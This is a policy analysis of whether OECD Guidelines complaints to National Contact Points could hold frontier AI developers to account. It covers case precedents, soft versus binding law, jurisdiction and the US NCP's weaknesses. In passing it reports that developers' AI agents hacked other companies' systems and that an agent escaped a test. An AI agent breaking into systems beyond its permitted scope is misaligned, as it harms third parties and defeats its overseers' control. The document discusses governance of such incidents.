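The Dutch NCP's Uber case is probably the most useful precedent for AI because it dealt with decisions made by software. In April 2021, an international alliance of app-based transport workers complained about how Uber treated its drivers. The OECD's *International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW) & Uber Technologies, Inc. (Uber)* lists seven countries where the issues arose, including India, Nigeria and the UK, and dates the initial assessment to June 2022. The two sides then failed to agree on terms of reference for mediation.

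In May 2025 the NCP found that Uber had not observed the Guidelines in three ways, according to the OECD's latest annual report. The NCP found that the way Uber deactivated drivers' accounts fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective ways to complain, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the alleged racial bias. It also found that Uber had done too little due diligence on whether drivers earned a living wage and had not consulted them properly.

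The drivers complained two years before governments added the technology provisions to the Guidelines. The NCP still criticised an automated system under the general provisions on due diligence, which should encourage anyone considering a complaint about AI. The four-year wait for a finding is less encouraging, since ChatGPT was released after the drivers filed and had been on the market for two and a half years by the time of the finding.

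The case against Telenor, a Norwegian company, concerned data. In July 2021 SOMO complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar about Telenor's decision to sell its phone network there to a Lebanese investment group. The organisations said Telenor had not properly examined the risks of the sale or consulted the people it affected.

Mediation led to a memorandum of understanding that provided for an independent study of Myanmar's information and communication technology, and the two sides agreed to explore a relief scheme for people whose digital footprint put them at risk. A further mediation session was then cancelled because of disagreements, especially over the scheme. In December 2025 the NCP found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and that the company should take an active role in providing a remedy. It recommended that Telenor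 keep working on the relief scheme, which could include financial support.

Telenor had little control over the network or its records once it had sold them, so a finding four years later could do little to prevent harm.

### Which country takes a digital case

None of these cases failed because the company provided its service online. The Ireland NCP was satisfied that the Guidelines covered Airbnb's Irish subsidiary and that its listings were sufficiently linked to the issues in the complaint. The subsidiary handles bookings outside the United States, China and Japan, which gave the NCP a clear reason to treat it as responsible. The NCP has also issued a final statement on complaints by Chagossian refugees against three internet domain companies.

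It is harder to predict which NCP will lead. Facebook and Airbnb both had Irish subsidiaries that ran their services across much of the world, yet the Irish NCP transferred the Facebook case and kept the Airbnb one. The Facebook case concerned Myanmar, which is outside the OECD's system, and this may explain why it went to the company's home NCP. The Irish NCP has not explained why it kept the Airbnb case.

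Home-country NCPs often lead even when the harm occurs in another adhering country. According to the OECD, the NCP of the company's headquarters led 67% of the 15 such cases that closed in 2025. One reason is that complainants and NCPs often want the company to change its policies, which managers at headquarters decide. This would apply especially to frontier developers, which usually train their models and design their safeguards centrally. A complaint against a US developer that victims file with a European NCP may therefore end up with the US NCP.

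A company based outside the system can also face a complaint if it operates in an adhering country. In August 2025 a customer complained to the Irish NCP about a product bought through Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform with an Irish company. According to the NCP's *Final Statement*, Temu coordinated a private settlement between the customer and the seller three months later. The customer received the money and withdrew the complaint before the NCP had decided whether to accept it. The case shows that a company can act quickly when it wants to, although a single purchase is much easier to settle than a dispute over how a company tests its AI models.

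Complainants can also try to reach a foreign technology company through its investors. In June 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a Swiss NGO, complained about ties between the bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese supplier of technology for the mass surveillance of Uyghurs. Some of those ties were nominee shareholdings, in which UBS was listed as the owner of shares it had bought for clients.

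The Swiss NCP accepted the complaint but said these shareholdings did not create a business relationship. BankTrack and OECD Watch criticised that view in *Swiss NCP misses the mark on UBS links to mass surveillance* (2021), pointing out that UBS was the listed owner. The case closed in December 2021, and OECD Watch records no resolution. A complaint about a bank that held shares in an AI developer for its clients could face the same objection.

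### Has anyone complained about a frontier AI developer?

No complaint about the safety of a frontier AI model appears to be public. The Rohingya complaint is against Meta, which is now a frontier developer, but it is about the company's social network, Facebook. The newest complaints on OECD Watch's list concern banks, mining companies, an oil trader and a seafood company.

A little-known complaint could still exist, because OECD Watch focuses on complaints from communities and NGOs, not individuals. Searching the OECD's database by company name may also miss it, since Facebook appears in the entry on the Rohingya case only as "a social media company".

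The OECD counted 13 complaints in the information and communication sector in 2025, nearly double the historical average. The sector includes AI companies, but the OECD does not say whether any of the 13 complaints was about one. It says NCPs' role in AI cases may keep changing now that it has published the AI Guidance.

### The PauseAI proposal

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. *Advocacy to OECD to slow down AGI developers*, an undated proposal for a volunteer project, suggested that the group could file complaints under the Guidelines against companies developing artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. It called for AI safety experts to help write the complaints.

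The volunteer expected the OECD to put the campaigners' questions to the companies, whose replies could then provide "material for legal actions, media attention or other campaign purposes". As a precedent, the volunteer cited a complaint about a BP pipeline, saying that it and related media work had prompted a British government investigation into corruption at the company. The volunteer accepted that circumstances might differ for AI developers but hoped that a similar investigation would slow them down.

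The plan relies on a misunderstanding of the process. An NCP, not the OECD, would question a developer, which could refuse to answer. If the developer answered, the confidentiality rules would normally prevent the campaigners from publishing the replies or using them in a lawsuit. In the Airbnb case, the NCP passed on the company's replies only after discussing confidentiality with the complainants and getting written assurances.

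The stated purpose could also damage the complaint. A developer could cite the proposal's title as evidence of bad faith, arguing that the campaigners wanted to slow the company down, not resolve a dispute. The Ireland NCP told the OECD that it had struggled to balance complainants' right to campaign with the need for good faith, and that parties who took a legalistic approach made the process less useful. If the campaigners did sue, the developer could ask the NCP to stop handling the complaint because of the parallel proceedings.

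Campaigners could still use what the NCP published. The Airbnb statement includes a summary of the company's defence, and the findings against Uber and Gamma gave their critics an official judgment to quote. But the direct evidence about Gamma's dealings with Bahrain came from a leak, not from the company's replies to the NCP. Campaigners who want an AI developer's internal documents would have a better chance in a court that could order the company to hand them over.

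## What does mediation lose without binding safety law behind it?

Most complaints to NCPs concern matters that governments also regulate by law. A mediator in a dispute over unpaid wages can use the law to work out what the employer owed, and the employer knows that the workers may go to court if the talks fail. Much less law would apply to a dispute over a frontier model's safeguards. The EU and a few US states now have binding safety rules for developers, but regulators enforce them, and people harmed in another country can make little direct use of them.

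### What the law does in older fields

The Guidelines' chapters on human rights and employment rely heavily on binding rules. Under Chapter IV, companies should respect human rights within the framework of internationally recognised rights, the treaty obligations of the countries where they operate, and national law. Chapter V refers to the standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency whose conventions bind the governments that ratify them. Chapter VII, on bribery, works alongside an OECD treaty that requires governments to criminalise bribing foreign officials.

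These rules help a mediator decide what counts as a breach. The ILO's convention on child labour generally sets the minimum working age at 15, so if a supplier employs a 12-year-old, the two sides can skip debating whether this is acceptable and discuss what the company should do about it. In the Heineken case, Congolese labour law gave the two sides a similar standard.

Chapter IX offers much less help with AI. Under it, companies should comply with national laws on technology, but its only examples are privacy, data protection and export controls. If the hospitals and the developer disagreed about whether the developer had tested its model enough, a mediator would first have to help them agree on what "enough" meant. The developer would know far more about the subject than the hospitals or the mediator.

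Law can also strengthen the company's position, as it did for Vedanta, which refused mediation after India's Supreme Court cleared its project. Most complaints since 2000 have failed, even though they were largely about labour, human rights and the environment, fields with plenty of law. NCPs would therefore probably do worse on AI safety unless something else made up for the missing rules.

### Why a company settles

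In a 1979 article on divorce, the legal scholars Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser called private negotiation "bargaining in the shadow of the law". What each side will accept depends on what it expects a court to award if talks fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospitals have a 20% chance of winning €50 million in court, and each side would spend €2 million on the case. On average, the hospitals would gain €10 million minus their costs, or €8 million, and the developer would lose €10 million plus its costs, or €12 million. Any settlement between €8 million and €12 million is better for both sides than a trial, and a mediator can help them find one.

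If no court will hear the claim, the hospitals can expect nothing from suing, and the developer has no reason to offer more than it would pay to avoid bad publicity. If that amount is €500,000, the most the hospitals can hope for falls from €12 million to €500,000.

Vague law can prevent a settlement too. If the hospitals put their chance of winning at 40% and the developer puts it at 10%, the hospitals will want at least €18 million and the developer will offer at most €7 million. Clear rules and earlier judgments bring such estimates closer together, but there are few of either for frontier models.

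A company may also adopt voluntary standards to persuade legislators that a new law is unnecessary. This gives it a reason to improve its conduct in general, but less reason to compensate particular victims, unless their complaint is likely to influence the legislators.

### Soft and hard law as partners and rivals

Whether law is hard or soft is a matter of degree. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) judge this by how far a rule creates a legal obligation, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal helped develop these three dimensions. On AI safety, the Guidelines are soft on all three, although NCPs have some authority to interpret them.

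Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, and it usually comes with better monitoring and enforcement. Soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on governments' sovereignty and is simpler to change as people learn more. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that these advantages of soft law are partly why actors often prefer it.

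AI safety has features that favour both hard and soft law. Shaffer and Pollack report that governments tend to choose hard law when co-operation is very valuable and cheating would be tempting and harmful. Those conditions apply to a race in which a developer can get ahead by testing less. But governments turn to soft law when the facts are uncertain, and nobody can confidently predict what next year's models will be able to do.

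Binding and non-binding rules can complement each other. Governments may begin with a non-binding standard and turn it into a treaty once they agree on more, or they may pass a binding law and fill in the details with softer guidance. The EU did the latter. Its AI Act sets quite general duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, describes how developers can meet them. Most of the leading Western developers signed at least the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

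Shaffer and Pollack mainly argue that earlier scholars overlooked cases in which governments or companies use one set of rules to undermine another. They expect this mostly when powerful governments disagree about who should bear the burdens of co-operation. Their leading example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, in which each side used international rules to counter the other's influence.

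Governments are similarly divided over AI. The EU has a binding law, while the US government prefers voluntary commitments and has promoted them abroad. In 2026 the G20 countries, including China, endorsed the US-backed Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that favours light regulation and advises against new regulatory agencies. OECD governments adopted the Guidelines in 1976 partly to head off a binding UN code, and a developer could argue in the same way that NCP mediation makes an AI safety law unnecessary. The Guidelines do not support that argument, because their preface recommends a "smart mix" that may include mandatory measures.

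### What binds frontier developers now

No treaty sets safety duties for frontier developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. Singapore has since proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

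The binding rules are therefore regional and local. The table also includes the voluntary White House Accord for comparison.

| Instrument | When it applies | What it asks of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
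| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Set up internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and board oversight |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may soon test these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents hacked other companies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

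The Act may not cover those incidents, however. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test was no longer a laboratory exercise once the agent broke into someone else's computers.

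The American state laws rely more on publicity. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. These fines are small for companies that spend billions on computing power, but a public lawsuit by a state attorney general could do more damage.

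All these laws would give a mediator useful material, particularly the published frameworks, which the hospitals could check for broken promises. But the laws would put much less pressure on the developer to settle. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties under SB 53, and the AI Act doesn't entitle the hospitals to compensation. A developer that paid the hospitals would still have to deal with the regulator.

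The laws won't necessarily give complainants evidence either. California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law, so even if a report described exactly how the gang had used the model, the hospitals and an NCP might not be able to read it.

### The federal government and the White House Accord

The United States has no general federal AI safety law, but its government has still forced a developer to withdraw models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues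 that the government's treatment of Anthropic made OpenAI's co-operation less than voluntary.

This is bargaining under a direct threat of law, and it produced results in weeks. But export controls protect American national security. The hospitals couldn't ask for them, and an NCP couldn't offer to have them lifted in return for a settlement.

The government also reviews new frontier models under a framework that it calls voluntary and has not published, so complainants can't use it to judge a developer's conduct. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

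The White House Accord, by contrast, is public. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they agreed to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intend.

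The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

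The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies set their own minimum standards, so one could meet every date with weak controls. Several signatories already had safety teams, so the promise to have one is easy to keep. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which only means that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule changed the conduct. Companies could largely comply with the Accord without it changing much of what they do.

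The Accord is also narrower than the safety dispute in the hospital example. Its promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, which fits an agent that escapes from a test. But a gang that tells a model to attack a hospital is misusing a model that may be working as designed. In a case about a runaway agent, a complainant could still cite the Accord as a code the developer had signed. Even a very small NCP could determine whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December.

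It is unclear how much the companies fear a stricter law. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Yet Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes a task force meant to prevent overregulation. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that the same task force has told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Developers may reasonably conclude that Washington will react strongly to an embarrassing incident but is in no hurry to write general rules.

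### Which other pressures would work

Publicity, lost trade support and the risk of a lawsuit have sometimes led companies to act even though an NCP could not punish them. Their effect on a frontier developer would vary widely.

Governments are important customers for AI developers. In May 2026 the US military announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An NCP's criticism could matter if officials considered it before awarding such contracts, but so far the US government has used its buying power for its own purposes. After a dispute over the terms of Anthropic's classified work, the defence department set out to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the two have been in court over it. A government that needs a developer's models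 may be reluctant to penalise it over harm to people in another country.

OpenAI's proposed federal framework would include a procurement gate, meaning safety conditions that developers must meet before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this gate, like the proposed audits, depends on prerequisites that OpenAI's plan doesn't spell out. Officials can't exclude unsafe models without an agreed way to identify them, and an NCP would face much the same problem.

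Business customers could act faster than governments, since many can switch models. They also respond to official approval. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that open-model developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" rivals. But customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank may drop a model that leaks its data but keep one that a gang has used against a hospital. An NCP statement would most influence buyers that could also be victims, such as a national health service.

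Investors seem a weaker source of pressure. The founders of Google and Meta control most of the votes at their companies, so other shareholders can't outvote them on safety. Investors counting on a developer's rapid growth may also dislike a settlement that slows it. They would probably take a determination seriously if it made a large fine or the loss of a major market more likely.

Reputation matters, but AI companies already have a poor one on safety. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Another critical document from the NCP, a little-known office, would be unlikely to change many minds. It could have more effect on a developer that presents itself as safer than its rivals, particularly if the NCP found that the developer had broken its own published promises.

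Lawsuits are more promising because they are the only form of pressure that can get victims money or internal documents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Patients could try to use it, but hospitals could not, because it covers only harm to individuals. The patients would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect injured them, which is difficult when a criminal gang carried out the attack.

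Prosecutors may also become involved. A June executive order directs the US Justice Department to enforce existing criminal laws against cyberattacks that use AI, including attacks by autonomous agents, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). This could worry a developer whose own agent had broken into a network. Their involvement could also halt a complaint, as happened in the Airbnb case.

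### When due diligence becomes a legal duty

A law requiring developers to carry out the due diligence described in the Guidelines would combine the two systems. The EU passed one in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and based its main steps on the OECD's, but delayed it in 2025 and narrowed it in 2026.

The original directive would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The new thresholds are 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, whatever the size of its workforce. Google and Meta easily exceed that threshold, and the largest specialist AI developers may do so by July 2029, when companies have to comply.

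The directive would help less with AI safety than its name suggests. It concerns human rights and the environment, and covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and parts of its supply and distribution chain. It generally doesn't cover customers' use of a product, which is the source of much of the danger from a frontier model. The hospitals could argue that the developer's weak safeguards were part of its own operations and threatened patients' right to life, but legislators did not write the directive with such a case in mind.

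The 2026 changes also removed a common EU rule on civil liability, so victims must rely on each country's law. National authorities will still be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would give a developer a good reason to carry out due diligence. But the threat of having to pay compensation does most to encourage a settlement, and that threat would depend on where the victims lived.

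### What competition does to a voluntary promise

Competition makes all these pressures less reliable. If the hospitals persuade a developer to test each new model for an extra two months before release, the agreement covers only that developer. Its rivals can release their models without the delay and win its customers, so even a developer that wants to test more has a reason to refuse. A law would impose the same delay on every company selling models in that market.

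Developers dislike even short delays. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the wider launch was approved less than two weeks later. An NCP that asked for a longer delay could offer nothing in return except a more favourable final statement.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must ultimately decide on the rules and safeguards for AI, and that no single lab should determine the pace of AI progress. The proposal would also suit a company that wanted to influence those rules, but the reasoning is sound because a developer can more easily accept a costly safeguard when it knows that its competitors have to accept it too.

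AI developers would keep some safety measures even under competitive pressure. Publishing a clearer incident policy, giving researchers a contact for reporting problems, or helping a hospital repair its systems costs little and doesn't delay a model. Mediation is much more likely to produce promises like these than a commitment to postpone a release or stop training.

### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law can point out that binding law is slow and incomplete. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later, whereas the Accord's first deadlines came three months after the companies signed it. Binding law can move faster, as California's SB 53 did when it took effect about a year after its introduction, but an international treaty would need the agreement of far more governments.

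The Guidelines have an even bigger head start because they already exist. Someone could file a complaint about a frontier model without governments having to negotiate anything first. But the Guidelines lose much of this advantage once a complaint arrives, because an average NCP case takes longer than California needed to write and pass its law.

A better argument is that soft law can cover conduct that legislators have not defined. Lawyers may spend years debating whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test. An NCP could examine the incident without settling that question, much as the Dutch NCP assessed Uber's algorithms under general provisions.

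Soft law can also be more ambitious, since governments will recommend things they would hesitate to require. The AI Guidance advises companies to stop development and deployment when severe harm is already occurring. The 38 OECD governments would probably not agree to put that in a treaty. A developer can ignore the advice, but a complainant can quote it and legislators can use it when drafting laws.

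Lawmakers have borrowed from voluntary standards before. Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California required large companies to do so, and the EU's due diligence directive grew out of OECD guidance. Lawmakers can also weaken such laws, as the EU later did with its directive.

Complaints can prepare the way for AI safety law only if other people can learn from them. A public determination that explained why a developer's testing fell short would give regulators and judges a worked example, even if the company rejected it. A confidential settlement like Heineken's would not provide one, and an AI developer would have even stronger reasons to insist on secrecy, because the terms might reveal weaknesses in a model still in use.

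## What difference does it make that frontier developers are based in few countries?

A public determination on a frontier developer's safety would probably have to come from the US NCP, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. A weak US NCP could therefore leave most of the industry without effective scrutiny. Clothing brands and mining companies are based in dozens of countries, so one weak NCP affects only part of those industries.

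The table lists examples of developers by home country, with the OECD's figures for each NCP's staff and its share of all complaints.

| Home country | Developers | NCP staff in 2025 | Share of complaints, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | 2 to 3 | 16% |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No NCP | None |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | More than 3 | 10% |
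| France | Mistral AI | More than 3 | 8% |
| South Korea | LG, Naver | More than 3 | 4% |
| Canada | Cohere | 2 to 3 | 2% |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Guidelines address every entity in a corporate group, so complainants would have good reason to file with the UK NCP. The UK NCP would have to coordinate with the US NCP on the complaint, because Google owns Google DeepMind. The other developers outside the United States and China are smaller, and their models generally trail the best American ones.

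### Reaching a Chinese developer

China has not adhered to the Guidelines. Neither has Singapore, so a Chinese developer that moved its headquarters there would still have no home NCP. But NCPs in other countries can take complaints about Chinese companies, because governments address the code to companies operating "in or from" their territories.

The French NCP has already handled a complaint about a company from a non-adhering country. In June 2023 two French members of parliament complained about Shein, which the OECD describes as a Chinese-Singaporean fast-fashion retailer, over working conditions, environmental harm and compliance with French law. Shein took part in mediation, but the two sides couldn't agree. In September 2025 the NCP found that the company had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the analysis. The NCP also noted that the company had tried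 to formalise a sustainability policy since the complaint. Complaints about companies from non-adhering countries over issues in adhering ones are still unusual. They made up 9% of the complaints closed in 2025 and none of those closed in 2024.

Shein probably had more reason to co-operate than an AI developer would, since it presumably wants to keep selling goods to French consumers. China Gold had its headquarters in British Columbia but ignored the Canadian NCP. It may have needed little from Canada.

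### Does offering an app count as operating in a country?

The Guidelines do not define "operating in", but a minimal legal presence may be enough. Strategos Group, a holding company, had only two apparent links to the United States: its incorporation in Delaware and a mailing address there, from which an agent forwarded its post to Colombia. In its 2024 final statement on the case, the US NCP still considered that Strategos appeared to operate in or from the United States. By that standard, a Chinese developer with a registered subsidiary in France would be covered.

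A developer without a subsidiary could argue that it only runs a website that people in France visit. In January 2025, the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority disagreed and restricted their use of Italian users' data.

An NCP would also have good grounds to disagree. A company that offers an app in French, sells subscriptions to people in France and collects their data is doing business there in any ordinary sense. Under paragraph 29 of the OECD's commentary, NCPs may also receive complaints about "issues taking place in their country", wording that does not require the company to have an office there.

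Downloadable model weights are a harder case. A developer may post a model on an American website, charge nothing and never learn who in France has downloaded it. Complainants could argue that the developer still operates in France, because the Guidelines cover technology licensing and the model came with a licence. But an NCP could reasonably decide that publishing a file does not amount to operating in every country where someone downloads it. No published NCP case appears to settle the question.

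It may be better to complain about a company that offers the model to others. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud services in early 2025, and both have a home NCP. Complainants could ask such a company to test the model, add safeguards or stop selling access to it. These measures would not affect people who run their own copies.

### Where the problem arises

Which NCPs could lead depends on the developer's home country and on where the problem arises.

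| Where the problem arises | If the developer is American | If the developer is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| In an adhering country, such as Germany | The German or US NCP | The German NCP, if the company operates there |
| In a non-adhering country, such as India | The US NCP | None, unless the company also operates in an adhering country |
| At the developer's headquarters, before any harm | The US NCP | Probably none |

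If an American model helps a gang attack hospitals in Germany, the general rule favours the German NCP to lead the case. In practice, the NCP of the country where the company is headquartered leads most such cases, and the share is rising. The German NCP could resist a transfer, or give up the lead and keep a supporting role. The concentration of developers in a few countries matters least in this situation, but more than the general rule suggests.

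India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have nearly two billion people, have no NCPs. For hospitals there, the developer's home NCP is usually the only one that can act. A quarter of the complaints that NCPs closed in 2025 concerned a company from an adhering country and events in a non-adhering one.

The Strategos case shows how hard it can be to pursue a complaint when a company moves abroad or an investor sells its stake. In 2016, three of several thousand workers whom a Congolese mining company had allegedly dismissed without compensation in 1997 complained to the Canadian NCP about Banro, the Canadian company that had owned most of the business. Banro went bankrupt and moved to the Cayman Islands, and the Canadian NCP noted that Banro no longer had meaningful economic ties to Canada. In 2021 the workers complained to the US NCP about an American investor, Gramercy, which sold its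 interest in the mines before the case ended.

Their third complaint, in April 2023, was about Strategos, which had apparently bought the mines. The US NCP wrote to the company's Delaware address and emailed its officials, using contact details from the US embassy in Kinshasa. The Colombian NCP visited its office in Bogotá. Strategos never replied. In August 2024 the US NCP declined the complaint because offering mediation to a company it could not reach would be pointless, but it recommended that Strategos talk to the workers.

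A frontier developer would be much easier to find, and it could not quickly move its engineers and data centres to the Cayman Islands. But the case sets a worrying precedent, because the NCP treated the company's silence as a reason to reject the complaint, even though it had found the main allegation plausible and the company apparently linked to it.

The concentration of developers in a few countries matters most when a developer takes risks at its headquarters before anyone has been harmed, for instance by training a dangerous model without securing it properly. People from any country can complain, but if the conduct takes place in California, NCPs outside the US have a weak claim to the case. Someone in Germany could argue that a disaster would affect Germany, but people in every other adhering country could argue the same. If the conduct takes place in China, possibly no NCP has a good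 claim, even though preventing a catastrophe depends on scrutiny before harm occurs.

### The US national contact point

The US NCP is an official in the State Department's economic bureau. According to the department's inspector general in *Inspection of the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs* (2025), the bureau's job is to protect and advance American economic, political and security interests. A presidential appointee manages its outreach to business, and one of its offices helps American firms compete for foreign government contracts.

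OECD Watch's *NCP US* credits the NCP for not being in a ministry focused on economics, trade or investment. That is fair to the State Department as a whole but overlooks the role of the bureau within it.

The bureau also provides the US representative on the OECD's Investment Committee, so it would have a say in how the Committee responded if OECD Watch objected to the US NCP's handling of an AI complaint.

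The office also received more complaints than any other NCP from 2023 to 2025, but had fewer staff than its British and French counterparts. It publishes no dedicated budget. Bureau staff told the inspectors that resources had not kept pace with their growing workload, including "business conduct mediations", which presumably means the NCP's cases. The bureau's acting head said her greatest challenge was planning for budget cuts. The inspectors finished their fieldwork in January 2025, before the department's reorganisation.

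The US NCP has a history of caution. Human Rights Watch's 2010 review, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called it passive and found that it had issued a final statement in only one of the cases sampled. It often declined to act because of parallel proceedings or because it saw no investment link between the company and the problem. It has since become more open to complaints. For example, it took a broad view of Strategos's American ties.

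It is less clear that the office has become more willing to judge companies. Before the office's peer review, a commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre urged it to follow other NCPs in deciding whether companies had breached the Guidelines. There is little sign that it now does so regularly. OECD Watch gives the US office only a partial score for assessing the issues when a party declines mediation.

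The International Labor Rights Forum's *Peer Review Calls for Strengthening of U.S. NCP* reports that the peer review called for a stronger US National Contact Point (NCP), but the Forum, a campaign group, thought the reviewers had not considered important input. Accountability Counsel's *United States* shows that the organisation, which supports communities harmed by investment projects, was still lobbying Congress for improvements in 2022. The US NCP is not among the eight offices in the first round of mandatory reviews, which began in 2025.

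In 2024 the Biden administration promised many of the changes that critics wanted. Under its plan, which Global NAPs' *USA* reproduces, the US NCP would publish the status of pending cases, release its initial assessments, adopt a policy against reprisals and routinely follow up on cases. The plan also proposed letting subject experts work alongside the NCP's mediators, which would be especially useful in a dispute about AI.

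Many of these changes required new rules, and it is unclear how many the department made before the administration left office. In August 2024 the NCP's procedures still quoted the 2011 tests for accepting a complaint. Publishing the status of pending cases would have shown what happened to the Rohingya refugees' complaint about Facebook.

The Trump administration then reorganised the State Department. The department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) told Congress that by 1 July the department would restructure or eliminate certain bureaus and offices that no longer advanced its objectives.

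The U.S. National Contact Point (NCP) survived, at least formally. OpenSanctions' *U.S. National Contact Point for the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, an entry in a database of public officials, lists the post under the bureau's new name, the Bureau of Economic, Energy, and Business Affairs. The official who holds it is also the senior adviser on corporate social responsibility. In 2025 the office organised between two and four promotional events and joined the team reviewing Norway's NCP.

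The United States' long-term commitment is harder to judge. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the country, and the State Department OIG has since reported that the government is still reviewing its engagement with international organisations generally. The United States remains an adherent, but if it left, most of the frontier industry would lose its home NCP, and complainants would have to rely on the developers' business in other adhering countries.

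### When the home government has a stake

The US government promotes its AI developers, buys their products and regulates them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI systems and gave a role in it to the Secretary of State, whose department also houses the US NCP.

A critical finding could therefore embarrass the government as well as the company. It might discourage foreign buyers, raise questions about a model that soldiers already use, or suggest that government reviewers missed a danger. OECD rules would allow the NCP to avoid these problems by recording that the developer declined mediation and making general recommendations.

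The government's interests could also make the NCP too harsh. While the defence department was in court with Anthropic, the company would have had reason to suspect that any NCP criticism was politically motivated. Complainants might not trust a finding that cleared a company the government favoured.

Under the 2023 commentary, governments should organise their NCPs to be impartial and to be seen as impartial, and NCPs should deal with conflicts of interest among the people who handle a case. The second safeguard addresses only part of the problem, because an official with no shares or friends in OpenAI may still work for a bureau that helps American companies win business abroad.

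Host governments can have similar conflicts of interest. The British government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral. A government might also welcome a finding against a foreign rival of a developer it hosts. The Guidelines say governments should not use them for protectionist purposes, but a developer could still question the motives behind an adverse finding.

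The structure of an NCP can reduce this risk. The French NCP includes unions and an employers' federation, so one ministry would find it harder to protect Mistral or punish a competitor. No independent experts decide the US NCP's cases. The advisory body that the Biden administration planned could have provided some outside scrutiny but would not have made the NCP's decisions.

### The case that concentration helps

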